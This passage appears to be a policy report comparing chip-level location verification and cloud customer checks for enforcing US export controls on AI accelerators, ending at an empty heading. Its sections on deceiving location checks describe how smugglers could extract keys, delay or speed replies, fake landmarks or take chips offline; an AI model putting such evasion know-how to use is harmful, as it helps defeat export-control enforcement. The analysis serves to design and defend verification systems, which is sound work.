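# Tracking AI chips or checking cloud customers: two ways to know who uses advanced accelerators

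## What does it mean to know who uses an AI chip?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI systems. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful accelerators, especially to China. To enforce such restrictions, a government has to find out who holds the chips and who computes on them. One way is to have chipmakers build checks into the chips, such as a proof of location or a licence the chip needs to run. The other is to require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers.

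### From designer to tenant

A single accelerator is of little strategic interest. Developers of frontier AI (general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capabilities) train a model by splitting the work across many chips joined by fast links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and reports that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year for a decade. In June 2025 the Colossus fleet of the AI company xAI held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a version with more memory) and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The same report adds that a single chip's specifications matter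 less than they seem to, because a buyer can usually reach the total computing power it wants by networking more chips together.

The production of AI chips is easy to survey. Nvidia dominates design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates fabrication, and high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate cited by O'Gara and colleagues. Sales are more dispersed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces Nvidia's sales channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy finished machines containing the chips from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Still others buy from resellers, which are supplied by a few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world. A chip can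 therefore change hands several times before anyone switches it on, and the designer's own records may not cover anything after the first sale.

Legal responsibility also weakens as chips pass from one seller to the next. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless those companies had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Warning signs in a deal oblige a seller to inquire, and it may not protect itself by avoiding the information. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but examining their books may be impractical without help from their governments.

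The company that ends up with an AI chip is often not the one that computes with it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI developers commonly rent computing power because large data centers cost so much to build. This arrangement is usually called cloud computing or infrastructure as a service. The owner holds title to the chips, the operator runs the data center, and the tenant rents the computing power. Meta, which mostly supplies its own computing, can be all three. In other cases, they may be three companies in three countries, and the tenant may have a tenant of its own. Tenants have remote access, meaning that they can use a chip over a network without possessing it.

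### What the export rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls. A company needs a licence from BIS to export a controlled chip to a restricted destination or customer. Under its published policies, BIS reviews some applications case by case and others with a presumption of denial. The rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

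To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate computations, which have the form A × B + C. The 2 is there because manufacturers' data sheets count each such computation as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and if a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest TPP counts. Controls apply from a TPP of 4,800, and from lower values for chips with high performance relative to their area. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of exactly 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers.

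Current chips are well over that TPP threshold. *Chip Specifications*, a list from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the speed of Nvidia's H200 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The newer B200 performs 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and half that at 16, so its TPP is 36,000 either way.

Licensing also depends on the chip's destination and who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located. BIS restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). Ownership can matter more than location. In January 2026, BIS moved exports of H200-class chips from the United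 States to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, but its Federal Register notice (2026) kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. On paper, an H200 then had a better chance of a licence if it was going to Shanghai than to a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

All of this concerns where chips go and who receives them. But a chip can stay in the country and with the buyer named on its licence and still be used full-time by a company that could not have bought it. BIS has known about this problem since at least 2023, when a commenter warned that Chinese users could send their workloads to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate.

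BIS issued the regulation in November 2026 to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments, according to its press release (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or the other embargoed places. "Significant" means access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total across all the chips at one data center or several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

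### Four questions in one

Knowing who uses an AI chip can thus mean knowing where the chip is, who owns it, who is using it, or what they are using it for. People often conflate these. Avellar and Grunewald sort verification methods by end-location, end-user and end-use, and their end-user category includes both entities that acquire chips and entities that only access computing power. Grouping them does no harm when a company buys chips and trains its own models on them, but when a tenant uses the chips, it hides the gap that the November rule addresses.

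A chip's location is a physical fact that an inspector can check by walking into the data hall and reading serial numbers, and it changes only if somebody moves the chip. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or party that its export authorization does not allow. A location check directly tests only whether the place is allowed, not whether the party is.

Ownership is a legal fact, and the evidence for it is in contracts and company registers. It can change without the chip moving, because someone can sell the hardware or the company that holds it. Buyers who want to evade controls sign contracts through shell companies and intermediaries, so a serious check has to identify the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the customer.

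It is harder to establish who uses a chip than where it is or who owns it, because the user can change while the location and owner stay the same. The operator's account records and bills are the natural evidence. But they identify the account holder, who may have let someone else use the computing capacity, and an operator can reassign chips from one customer to another within a day.

Purpose is the hardest of the four to determine. Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably tell large-scale training from other workloads and measure how much computing a job used, mostly from data they already have. But to see what data a customer trained on, a provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data. Purpose also matters legally, because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, exempts commercial recommender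 systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies run. A Chinese-owned tenant may therefore need a licence for its language model but not for its shopping recommendations, even if both run on the same chips.

### A Malaysian example

Suppose a US server maker sells 4,000 accelerators to a data-center operator in Malaysia. The operator runs the chips in its own building and rents them to a firm in Singapore, which sublets them to a company whose ultimate parent is in China. Every party except the last may believe it is behaving properly.

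The quantity is modest by frontier standards but well above the rule's threshold. If the chips are H200s, they total about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold, and subleasing 758 of them (19%) would be enough to cross it. If they are B200s, they total 144 million TPP, and subleasing 334 would be enough.

Since November 19, 2026, the sale has also needed a licence, because the new rule put Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil on a list of countries with a high risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or US parent are exempt if the seller files reports. The rule still applies if the server maker got its licence honestly and the sublease began a year later. BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to obtain a licence when a data center starts to supply significant computing power, "directly or indirectly", to a company with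 a Chinese parent, so the arrangement can become unlawful even if no chip moves or changes owner.

| Question | Answer in the example | Who is best placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | In the Malaysian data center named on the licence | The operator, or an inspector on site |
| Who owns them? | The Malaysian operator | The seller, from the contract and company records |
| Who is using them? | A company with a Chinese parent | The Singapore firm; the operator may see only the Singapore firm's account |
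| What for? | Unknown | The company itself; the operator can estimate from usage data |

An inspector who counted serial numbers would find 4,000 out of 4,000.

### Two approaches and five tests

The chip-level approach uses the hardware itself as a source of evidence or control. In delay-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place times a chip's signed reply, and the delay gives the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. In on-chip licensing, which O'Gara and colleagues discuss as "offline licensing", the chip works fully only while it holds a valid authorization. Both methods concern possession of the hardware. In the Malaysian case, a location check would confirm that the chips are in Malaysia, which nobody disputes. A licensing scheme could stop the chips from working fully, but only after someone had discovered the sublease by other means.

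Customer verification, or KYC ("know your customer"), relies on evidence from the parties. A seller or cloud provider checks who a customer is and who controls it, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. Avellar and Grunewald consider such checks by chip exporters useful for screening before a sale but useless for monitoring afterwards. A cloud provider is better placed to monitor because it deals with its customer for as long as the chips are running. In the Malaysian case, such checks address the right question, but whether they would produce the right answer depends on how thoroughly the Singapore firm investigates its own customer and what it reports to the operator.

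This report compares the two methods on five tests. Coverage is the share of relevant chips and users that a method reaches. The relevant chips include those for sale and for rent, new chips and those already in use, and chips from designers who take no part in a US scheme. Resistance to cheating is the effort needed to defeat the method. Avellar and Grunewald count an imperfect method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, but O'Gara and colleagues, who consider attackers up to and including states, set a much higher bar for tamper protection.

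Maturity is how far a method has moved from proposal to routine practice. Cost includes the burden on owners, operators and tenants as well as the money that governments and chipmakers spend. Lead time is how long a method would take to start working at scale. It varies as much within each approach as between the approaches, because a firmware change can reach existing chips while a circuit change has to wait for a new chip design.

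Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based location verification as novel and highly effective, and stricter customer checks as established and of medium effectiveness. These ratings don't show which tool is stronger, because location verification checks where a chip is and customer checks cover who is renting it. Despite its higher rating, location verification would detect nothing wrong in the Malaysian sublease.

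## How can a chip prove where it is?

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close to the sender. Delay-based location verification relies on this fact. A trusted server, which researchers call a landmark server or landmark, times the chip's replies. US bills call the method "ping-based", after the ping, a short message that computers exchange to measure delay.

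In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank IAPS, Brass and Aarne (2024) worked out how the method could help enforce export controls. A later, undated design document with the same title describes the steps for building such a system.

### A signature from the chip

The timing of a reply is of little use unless the landmark can verify which chip sent it, and attestation makes this possible. During production, the chipmaker places a unique secret key in a protected part of the chip and issues a matching certificate. The chip can use the key to sign a message, which means computing a number that nobody without the key could compute. Anyone with the certificate can check the signature.

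A location check begins when the landmark sends the chip a challenge, typically a new random number. The chip signs the number and returns it. An earlier reply can't be reused, because it carries a signature on a different number. The signed reply can also cover the state of the chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) explains that Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing (a feature that protects data during processing) can sign measurements of their own firmware and configuration. A verifier can then check whether the software has been altered.

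Most accelerators cannot run this exchange alone. In the design document, the server's general-purpose processor (CPU) communicates with the landmark and relays messages that the accelerator has signed. The CPU must not be able to copy the accelerator's key or use it remotely. Otherwise the timing would show only where the CPU is, and the accelerator could be somewhere else.

The key also has to stay secret from the chip's owner, who might extract it from the hardware. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel therefore propose recognising a GPU by the physical peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Alpay and Alpay tried a similar idea on rented GPUs by timing memory reads from each part of the processor. The pattern of timings hardly changed during six hours at full load, and it distinguished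 two GPUs without error. But the two GPUs were different models, so the test did not show that the method can distinguish GPUs of the same model.

### From delay to distance

In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond (ms), so:

greatest distance in km = one-way delay in ms × 200

The landmark measures the round-trip time and halves it. Halving is safe even if the outward and return routes differ, since the signal still has to cover the distance twice. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the result, whether the delay comes from a long cable or from the chip computing the signature.

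Brass and Aarne work through two cases using real delays between data centers. In one, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way delay is 4.665 ms:

4.665 × 200 = 933 km

The chip must therefore be within 933 km of Osaka. The nearest Chinese territory, where China meets Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km away, just outside that range. Part of North Korea is within range, but Brass and Aarne consider it extremely unlikely that a chip there could reach Osaka in under 5 ms, because the country is so poorly connected to the global internet.

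In the other case, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The one-way delay to Osaka is now 24.24 ms:

24.24 × 200 = 4,848 km

This circle contains both Shanghai and Tokyo. The measurement does not show that the chip is in China, but it cannot rule that out, so Brass and Aarne would have regulators investigate.

Both results greatly overstate the real distance. Osaka is only about 400 km from Tokyo and 1,360 km from Shanghai. Cables do not follow straight lines, and networks often send traffic by indirect routes. Brass and Aarne give the example of a data packet that travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. They also report an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

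A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because a signal from farther away could not have arrived in time. But a slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion may have delayed the reply, or the chip's owner may have delayed it on purpose.

Brass and Aarne propose a hard time limit. If a chip takes longer to reply, the regulator treats its location as unverified. The limit in milliseconds is the distance in kilometers from the landmark to the nearest barred territory, divided by 200. For Osaka and China, that is about 4.8 ms, and the Tokyo chip passes by just over 0.1 ms. A landmark in Tokyo would leave a much larger margin.

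The formula also assumes that nobody has a faster connection than fibre. Radio and laser links carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious regulator could use that figure instead, so that no technology could beat the limit, but every circle would grow by half. The Tokyo chip's circle would reach 1,400 km and include part of China, so an honest owner would fail the check. After some experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne expect this stricter version to fail to clear properly located chips often, perhaps more than half the time.

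### Combining measurements

Congestion can lengthen a delay but never shorten it below the physical minimum, so the shortest of many measurements is the most informative. The design document follows *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) in having each landmark take about 20 measurements in a row and keep the lowest.

A single landmark can only place the chip somewhere within a circle, with no direction. If several landmarks measure the same chip, it must be in the area where all their circles overlap. That area is smallest when the landmarks surround the chip and are all close to it.

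To shrink the circles further, landmarks can measure how fast data actually travels across the internet in their region. They ping one another and, since their positions are known, record the delay for each distance. The design document proposes fitting a curve to these records so that about 95% of the pairs fall within the distance it predicts. This curve gives a much tighter estimate than the speed of light in fibre, but it is no longer a physical guarantee, because the remaining 5% or so of pairs are farther apart than the curve predicts.

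Sheng and colleagues also designed their method to keep working when some landmarks are faulty or dishonest. To reduce false alarms, the design document proposes repeating the whole check over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. This filters out temporary congestion but does not help a data center whose traffic always takes a roundabout route. In that case, the verifier would have to ask the internet provider how its network runs.

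### Clearing a known chip and finding an unknown one

For export controls, the main task is to confirm that a chip is outside the barred countries. Brass and Aarne treat this as much easier than finding a chip whose location is unknown. One fast reply from the chip to one landmark is enough, because its exact location within the permitted area doesn't matter.

They estimate that several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world for this purpose. Western Europe, Africa, Australia and the Americas would need only a few each, because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, one landmark might cover only a single city or small region, because ruling out a nearby location requires a faster reply. Under the formula, a landmark in Seoul needs a reply within 3 ms to rule out Qingdao, about 600 km away across the Yellow Sea. A landmark in Gdansk,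 Poland, would need one within half a millisecond to rule out the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away.

Finding a chip at an unknown location takes fast replies from several directions, which requires a dense network of landmarks around every place where the chip might be. The chip must also reply to the landmarks, which it can't do if a smuggler keeps it off the public internet. Brass and Aarne stress that their method would not allow monitoring without the owner's cooperation. It lets owners make a claim about location that others can check.

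A missing reply can still be useful if the regulator knows to expect one. That requires a chip registry, which records each chip's serial number, owner and expected location. Even then, a missing reply may have an innocent cause. Firewalls normally block pings from outside, so data centers would have to reconfigure their networks to let the landmarks' pings through. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip cannot take part until somebody has installed and connected it, so the method would miss any diversion during shipping or storage. The design document proposes that owners report when they resell a chip or take it out of service.

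### Why not GPS or IP addresses?

GPS is far more precise, with an error of roughly 3 to 100 metres. But a GPS device calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it, so the verifier has to trust both the signals and the report. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to imitate. Brass and Aarne cite researchers who built a working attack for about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. GPS receivers also need a fairly clear view of the sky, which a chip inside a metal rack in a data center does not have.

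A forged satellite signal can make a chip appear to be anywhere in the world. Manipulating delays to make a chip look closer to a landmark is much harder, because a real signal has to reach the landmark sooner. Satellite positioning could still supplement delay measurements. The design document suggests that data centers near sensitive borders could install antennas for Europe's Galileo satellites, which broadcast signals that a receiver can authenticate.

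An IP address identifies a device's connection to the internet, and commercial databases match addresses to places. Anyone can appear to have a different address by sending traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) or other relay. The databases can also be wrong. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) mentions a study of 6,042 relays in the Tor anonymity network, 194 of which were in a different country from the one listed for their address.

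Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared these options with physical, video and mail-in inspections and with inventory software, using four criteria: a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four, CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* None of the others met the security criterion.

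### How accurate are the measurements?

Most accuracy tests have used ordinary servers. Kohls and Diaz ran theirs in simulation and on Nym, an anonymity network where their software was installed on 3,460 servers. Alpay and Alpay measured delays on the internet connections of rented GPU machines and checked whether those delays would also fit 11 false locations around the world.

| Test | Landmarks | Result |
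|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz, simulation | 40–80 per server | Median error 103 km; correct country in 92% of cases |
| Kohls and Diaz, live network | 40–80 per server | Median error 60 km |
| Sheng and colleagues, United States | 450 | Error of roughly 100 km |
| Alpay and Alpay, machine in Sofia | 30 | Within 3,168 km of one landmark; 9 of 11 false locations rejected |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site; all 11 rejected |
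| Alpay and Alpay, V100 (an older Nvidia GPU) | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site; all 11 rejected |

The number of landmarks matters less than how near they are. The B200 and the V100 had almost the same number, but the result for the B200 was six times as precise. Its nearest landmark got a reply in 0.79 ms, which by the formula puts the machine within 79 km. The V100's closest useful landmark could only place it within 298 km. Replies from the machine in Sofia took so long that the measurements could not rule out Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay explain that networks give low priority to the kind of message used in that test and may route it indirectly, which makes the circles too large.

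With a 92% success rate in naming the country, a check would assign about one server in twelve to the wrong one. Some of these errors, such as confusing Belgium with the Netherlands, make no difference for export controls. Kohls and Diaz's figure does not separate them from errors that would place a server on the wrong side of a barred country's border, so it is a poor guide to how many false alarms an export-control system would raise.

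None of these tests timed a signature from an AI chip. The landmarks in Alpay and Alpay's study measured the delay to an open port on the server. The time a GPU takes to sign a challenge would add to that delay and widen the circles. The results therefore suggest how precisely a chip could be located over the internet if signing added no delay.

Estimates of the best achievable precision differ. Brass and Aarne cite a 2023 algorithm with a median error below 10 km, given excellent landmark coverage. CSET puts the limit at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either would be precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. But a check accurate to 20 miles could not reliably tell a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia, or confirm that a chip is in the building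 named on its licence.

### What companies have built

Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but rudimentary prototype of delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. This matters because the H100 is an older chip that data centers already own in large numbers. Brass and Aarne had predicted that the H100's existing security hardware would probably be enough and that a firmware update could add the rest.

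Nvidia has moved from an optional monitoring service to a requirement for some customers. In December 2025, it announced software to let data-center operators track the power use, temperature and faults of their GPUs. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia also confirmed that it was developing location verification based on communication delays between chips and its servers. This feature would reportedly start on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200.

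The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Converge Digest (2026) reported that it was free and worked on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. But attestation, the part that proves a chip's identity, worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to a daily.dev summary of Nvidia's announcement. Owners of Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, could therefore use the service to monitor their chips but not to get a signed proof of identity, even though the prototype suggests that the H100 hardware can produce one. This gap affects a large number of chips. Of the 230,000 accelerators that xAI had in June 2025, 200,000 were Hopper chips.

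On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said customers could use the service to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that the service covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. xAI alone had more than twice that many in mid-2025. Nvidia did not explain in the announcement how the tool determines a location. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia also gave no start date or list of covered chips, and did not say what would happen to operators that refuse.

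In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia later required customers to use its own tool, which makes his account more believable but doesn't show that the tool would satisfy the bill.

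Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security purposes, according to two people with direct knowledge of its operations cited by Reuters in May 2025. Google owns these chips, so its system does not have to work against an owner who wants to hide them.

### The tenant

None of these systems would expose the sublease in the Malaysian example, because a chip's location does not show who is renting it. The chip's signature does not show this either, because the signing key belongs to the hardware and does not change when the operator assigns the chip to another customer.

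Monitoring software such as Fleet Intelligence records each GPU's location and how heavily it is working. The utilisation data could reveal that a supposedly idle cluster is busy, but it does not identify the customer using it. The design document excludes from its system's scope any chips that restricted users rent in permitted countries, and leaves them to other enforcement measures.

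## How hard is it to deceive a location check?

A location check relies on physics, but also on things that an attacker can change. These include the secret key in the chip, the firmware that signs with the key, and the network path that the reply takes. The regulator also has to trust the landmarks. A weakness in any of these can make a false location look true.

### The key and the firmware

If someone copies a chip's key into another device, that device can stay in Tokyo and answer every challenge while the real chip runs in Shanghai. The replies arrive on time with valid signatures, so the check doesn't detect the deception. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore treat key extraction as the main security problem for location checks. They note that the H100 has such a key but that it is unclear how well the chip protects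 it. They think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the protections on today's chips were meant for clouds, where customers who share hardware need protection from one another's software. In export control, by contrast, the attacker may own the chip and can take it to a laboratory.

Keys can also leak after a chip is retired. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that someone who extracted the identifying secrets from a retired chip could in theory transfer its identity to another chip. Landmarks could reject the certificates of retired chips, but only if owners report the retirements.

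One countermeasure is tamper-evident hardware, which keeps lasting traces of any attempt to open it. Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect. It has to make cheating cost companies and smugglers more than complying, and ensure that cheating by states leaves evidence an inspector could find later, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material. The nuclear comparison works better for treaties than for export controls, because a treaty partner may admit inspectors, while a Chinese company with smuggled chips has no reason to let anyone examine them.

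An attacker may try to alter the firmware or exploit a mistake in it. Secure boot, which the H100 already has, makes a chip run only firmware with the manufacturer's signature. Attestation then lets the landmark reject outdated versions. A firmware flaw can do more damage than one stolen key, because attackers may be able to exploit it on every chip with the same version until the manufacturer fixes it. Monitoring software on the operator's servers offers even less assurance because the operator can disable or remove it, as Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS*.

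### Recognising a chip without a stored key

Manufacturing leaves small physical differences between chips of the same model. *DrawnApart* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) used differences in speed between a GPU's execution units to recognise devices on the web. Two projects from 2026 apply similar ideas to AI chips, so that attackers have no key to steal.

In Tee and Happel's program, a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. A number called a seed varies the details of the race, so each seed produces a different pattern, or fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the chipmaker would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds that no earlier check had used and compare the result with the record, so an attacker could not reuse an old answer.

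They tested the program on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in all. For each seed, they used eight of a chip's runs as its record and tried to match the other two against the records of all 24 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3–99.5%). Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (98.5–100%). These are good results for chips of the same model, but an error rate of 1% would still produce 1,000 mismatches each time a regulator checked 100,000 chips.

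Tee and Happel say the method needs tests on more chips and seeds. They have not yet shown that fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, or that an attacker could not simulate a chip or speed up the program.

Slowness is a serious problem for location checks in particular. Each fingerprint run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation is 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km under the delay formula. A landmark could time a quick signed reply and request the fingerprint separately, but then two different devices could answer. Registration would also take almost 12 hours per chip, assuming eight runs per seed and enough seeds for one check a day over five years.

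Alpay and Alpay designed their "topology certificate" for customers who rent a GPU from a provider they do not trust. A program with no special access to the machine summarizes the chip's memory timings and combines the summary with network measurements and digital fingerprints of the code and data. Anyone can check the resulting certificate without a GPU.

The program ran on five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200 and two other Blackwell models. The memory timings showed the class of each chip. The V100 behaved as a single unit, while the H200's processing units split into two groups of 66 and the B200's into two groups of 74. A provider that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100 would therefore fail the check.

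The evidence that the certificate can identify an individual chip is much weaker, because the 358 processing units that the program sorted without error came from only two GPUs, which were different models. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that timings can distinguish chips of the same model. That case is harder and more relevant, because a smuggler would probably leave one H200 behind to answer checks meant for another. Alpay and Alpay also acknowledge that the certificate does not prove that the firmware is intact, and that whoever controls the machine can refuse to run the program or cut the power.

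### The network path and the landmarks

An attacker who can't steal a key can still delay every reply, which enlarges the circle around each landmark until it includes both the real location and the claimed one. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study in which such delays moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Setting a hard time limit on replies defeats this tactic.

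Making replies faster is more useful to a smuggler. A private fibre line avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, so a distant chip can seem closer than it is. No fibre line from China could beat the limit in the Osaka example, but a private line could beat the tighter curve fitted to ordinary internet delays, which makes the more precise method easier to cheat.

Radio or laser links could in principle carry a reply faster than fibre. Brass and Aarne doubt this would be practical, since converting the signal from fibre to radio and back takes time. They also suggest that regulators could work with internet companies to trace the route a reply took.

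Denser landmarks allow shorter time limits, which make it harder to hide a detour through extra cable. Rajaraman and colleagues propose avoiding the public internet by putting a 5G radio inside the GPU's package and a licensed carrier's base station at each data center. In their simulation, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the time limit was 2.60 ms, enough to hide a detour of about 260 km. The system rejected every reply relayed from 300 km or more. With ordinary 5G, the gap was 39.28 ms, enough to hide a detour of more than 3,900 km. But they simulated only one chip on an otherwise idle network, and their design would require new hardware.

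A chip registry limits the locations a smuggler can claim for a chip. Brass and Aarne estimate that delaying replies could reliably hide a chip's true location only if the chip were within several hundred kilometres of its registered location. Someone in South Africa with chips registered in Canada would have to slow the replies so much that the delay would look suspicious.

Attackers can also target the landmarks. In another study that Brass and Aarne cite, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the measured location by about 700 km. The IAPS design document proposes using Sheng and colleagues' fault-tolerant method, spreading landmarks across several hosting companies, and having them attest to their own software. But each added landmark is another machine to protect, and those within a hostile state's reach are especially exposed.

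A data-center owner could also set up fake landmarks. Scott Best of the chip-technology company Rambus describes this risk in Semiconductor Engineering for chips that measure their own distance from known servers. To prevent this, the chip can accept only servers that prove their identity. If the real landmark does the timing, a fake one doesn't help the owner, because the real one still gets no reply.

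### Resellers, smugglers and states

Brass and Aarne classify attackers by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. A careless reseller who asks no questions about a buyer is unlikely to have a plan to deceive a landmark. The chips will either respond from the wrong country or stop responding, and the registry will show who last had them. Even a crude check would probably catch this reseller.

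A professional smuggler has money and technical help but needs to stay hidden. The buyer of a large cluster could afford to rent a private fibre line, which Brass and Aarne estimate would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a distance like that between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. Keys are harder to steal in bulk. Ansari expects well-resourced groups outside government to manage physical attacks on selected chips but not on an industrial scale. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler with a cluster of 4,000 chips must steal 4,000 keys, unless he finds a flaw that all the chips share.

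A state may have laboratories that can open a chip and read or alter its circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, which could affect an entire production run. A state may also not mind being caught, and it can ignore the check if the chips are on its own territory.

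A location check that a state can defeat may still be hard for a smuggler to defeat. Without a check, the smuggler can stop the deception once the chips have passed the last inspection. With one, the smuggler has to obtain chips registered near their real destination and keep up the deception for as long as the chips run. A single mistake could expose the front company and its other shipments. But the smuggler faces these difficulties only if the chips have to respond to the check. It is much easier to disconnect them from the public internet so that they don't respond.

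### Chips that stop answering

A landmark gets no reply from a smuggled chip that is offline, just as it gets none from a chip in transit or storage, so the check's effectiveness depends on how the regulator treats missing replies. If the regulator excuses all of them, smugglers can evade the system by unplugging a cable, but if it treats every one as a violation, it will accuse owners whenever equipment breaks.

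A workable rule would set a deadline for a new chip's first reply. It would also require owners to report planned interruptions, along with the resales and retirements that the IAPS design document already covers. The regulator could then compare the reports with normal failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the Malaysian data center with 4,000 accelerators would replace 18 a year. A report of 400 failed chips would stand out, but a report of 25 might not, even if seven of them had gone to China.

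The regulator has to inspect the chip in person to close this gap. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS select serial numbers at random and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. They suggest this as a general check, but it would suit silent chips well because it works without power or a network connection. Staff would have to watch for replicas and swapped serial numbers, which smugglers have used to stage inspections.

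Mark Tehranipoor, co-founder of the chip-security company Caspia Technologies, told Semiconductor Engineering about a system in which neighbouring machines regularly ping one another to detect if one is removed. The system does not reveal where the machines are, so it would miss the removal of the whole group.

None of this helps with chips that have already disappeared. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. BIS has no central registry of chips and their owners, so it can't tell which chips should be replying to location checks but aren't.

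### False alarms in a large fleet

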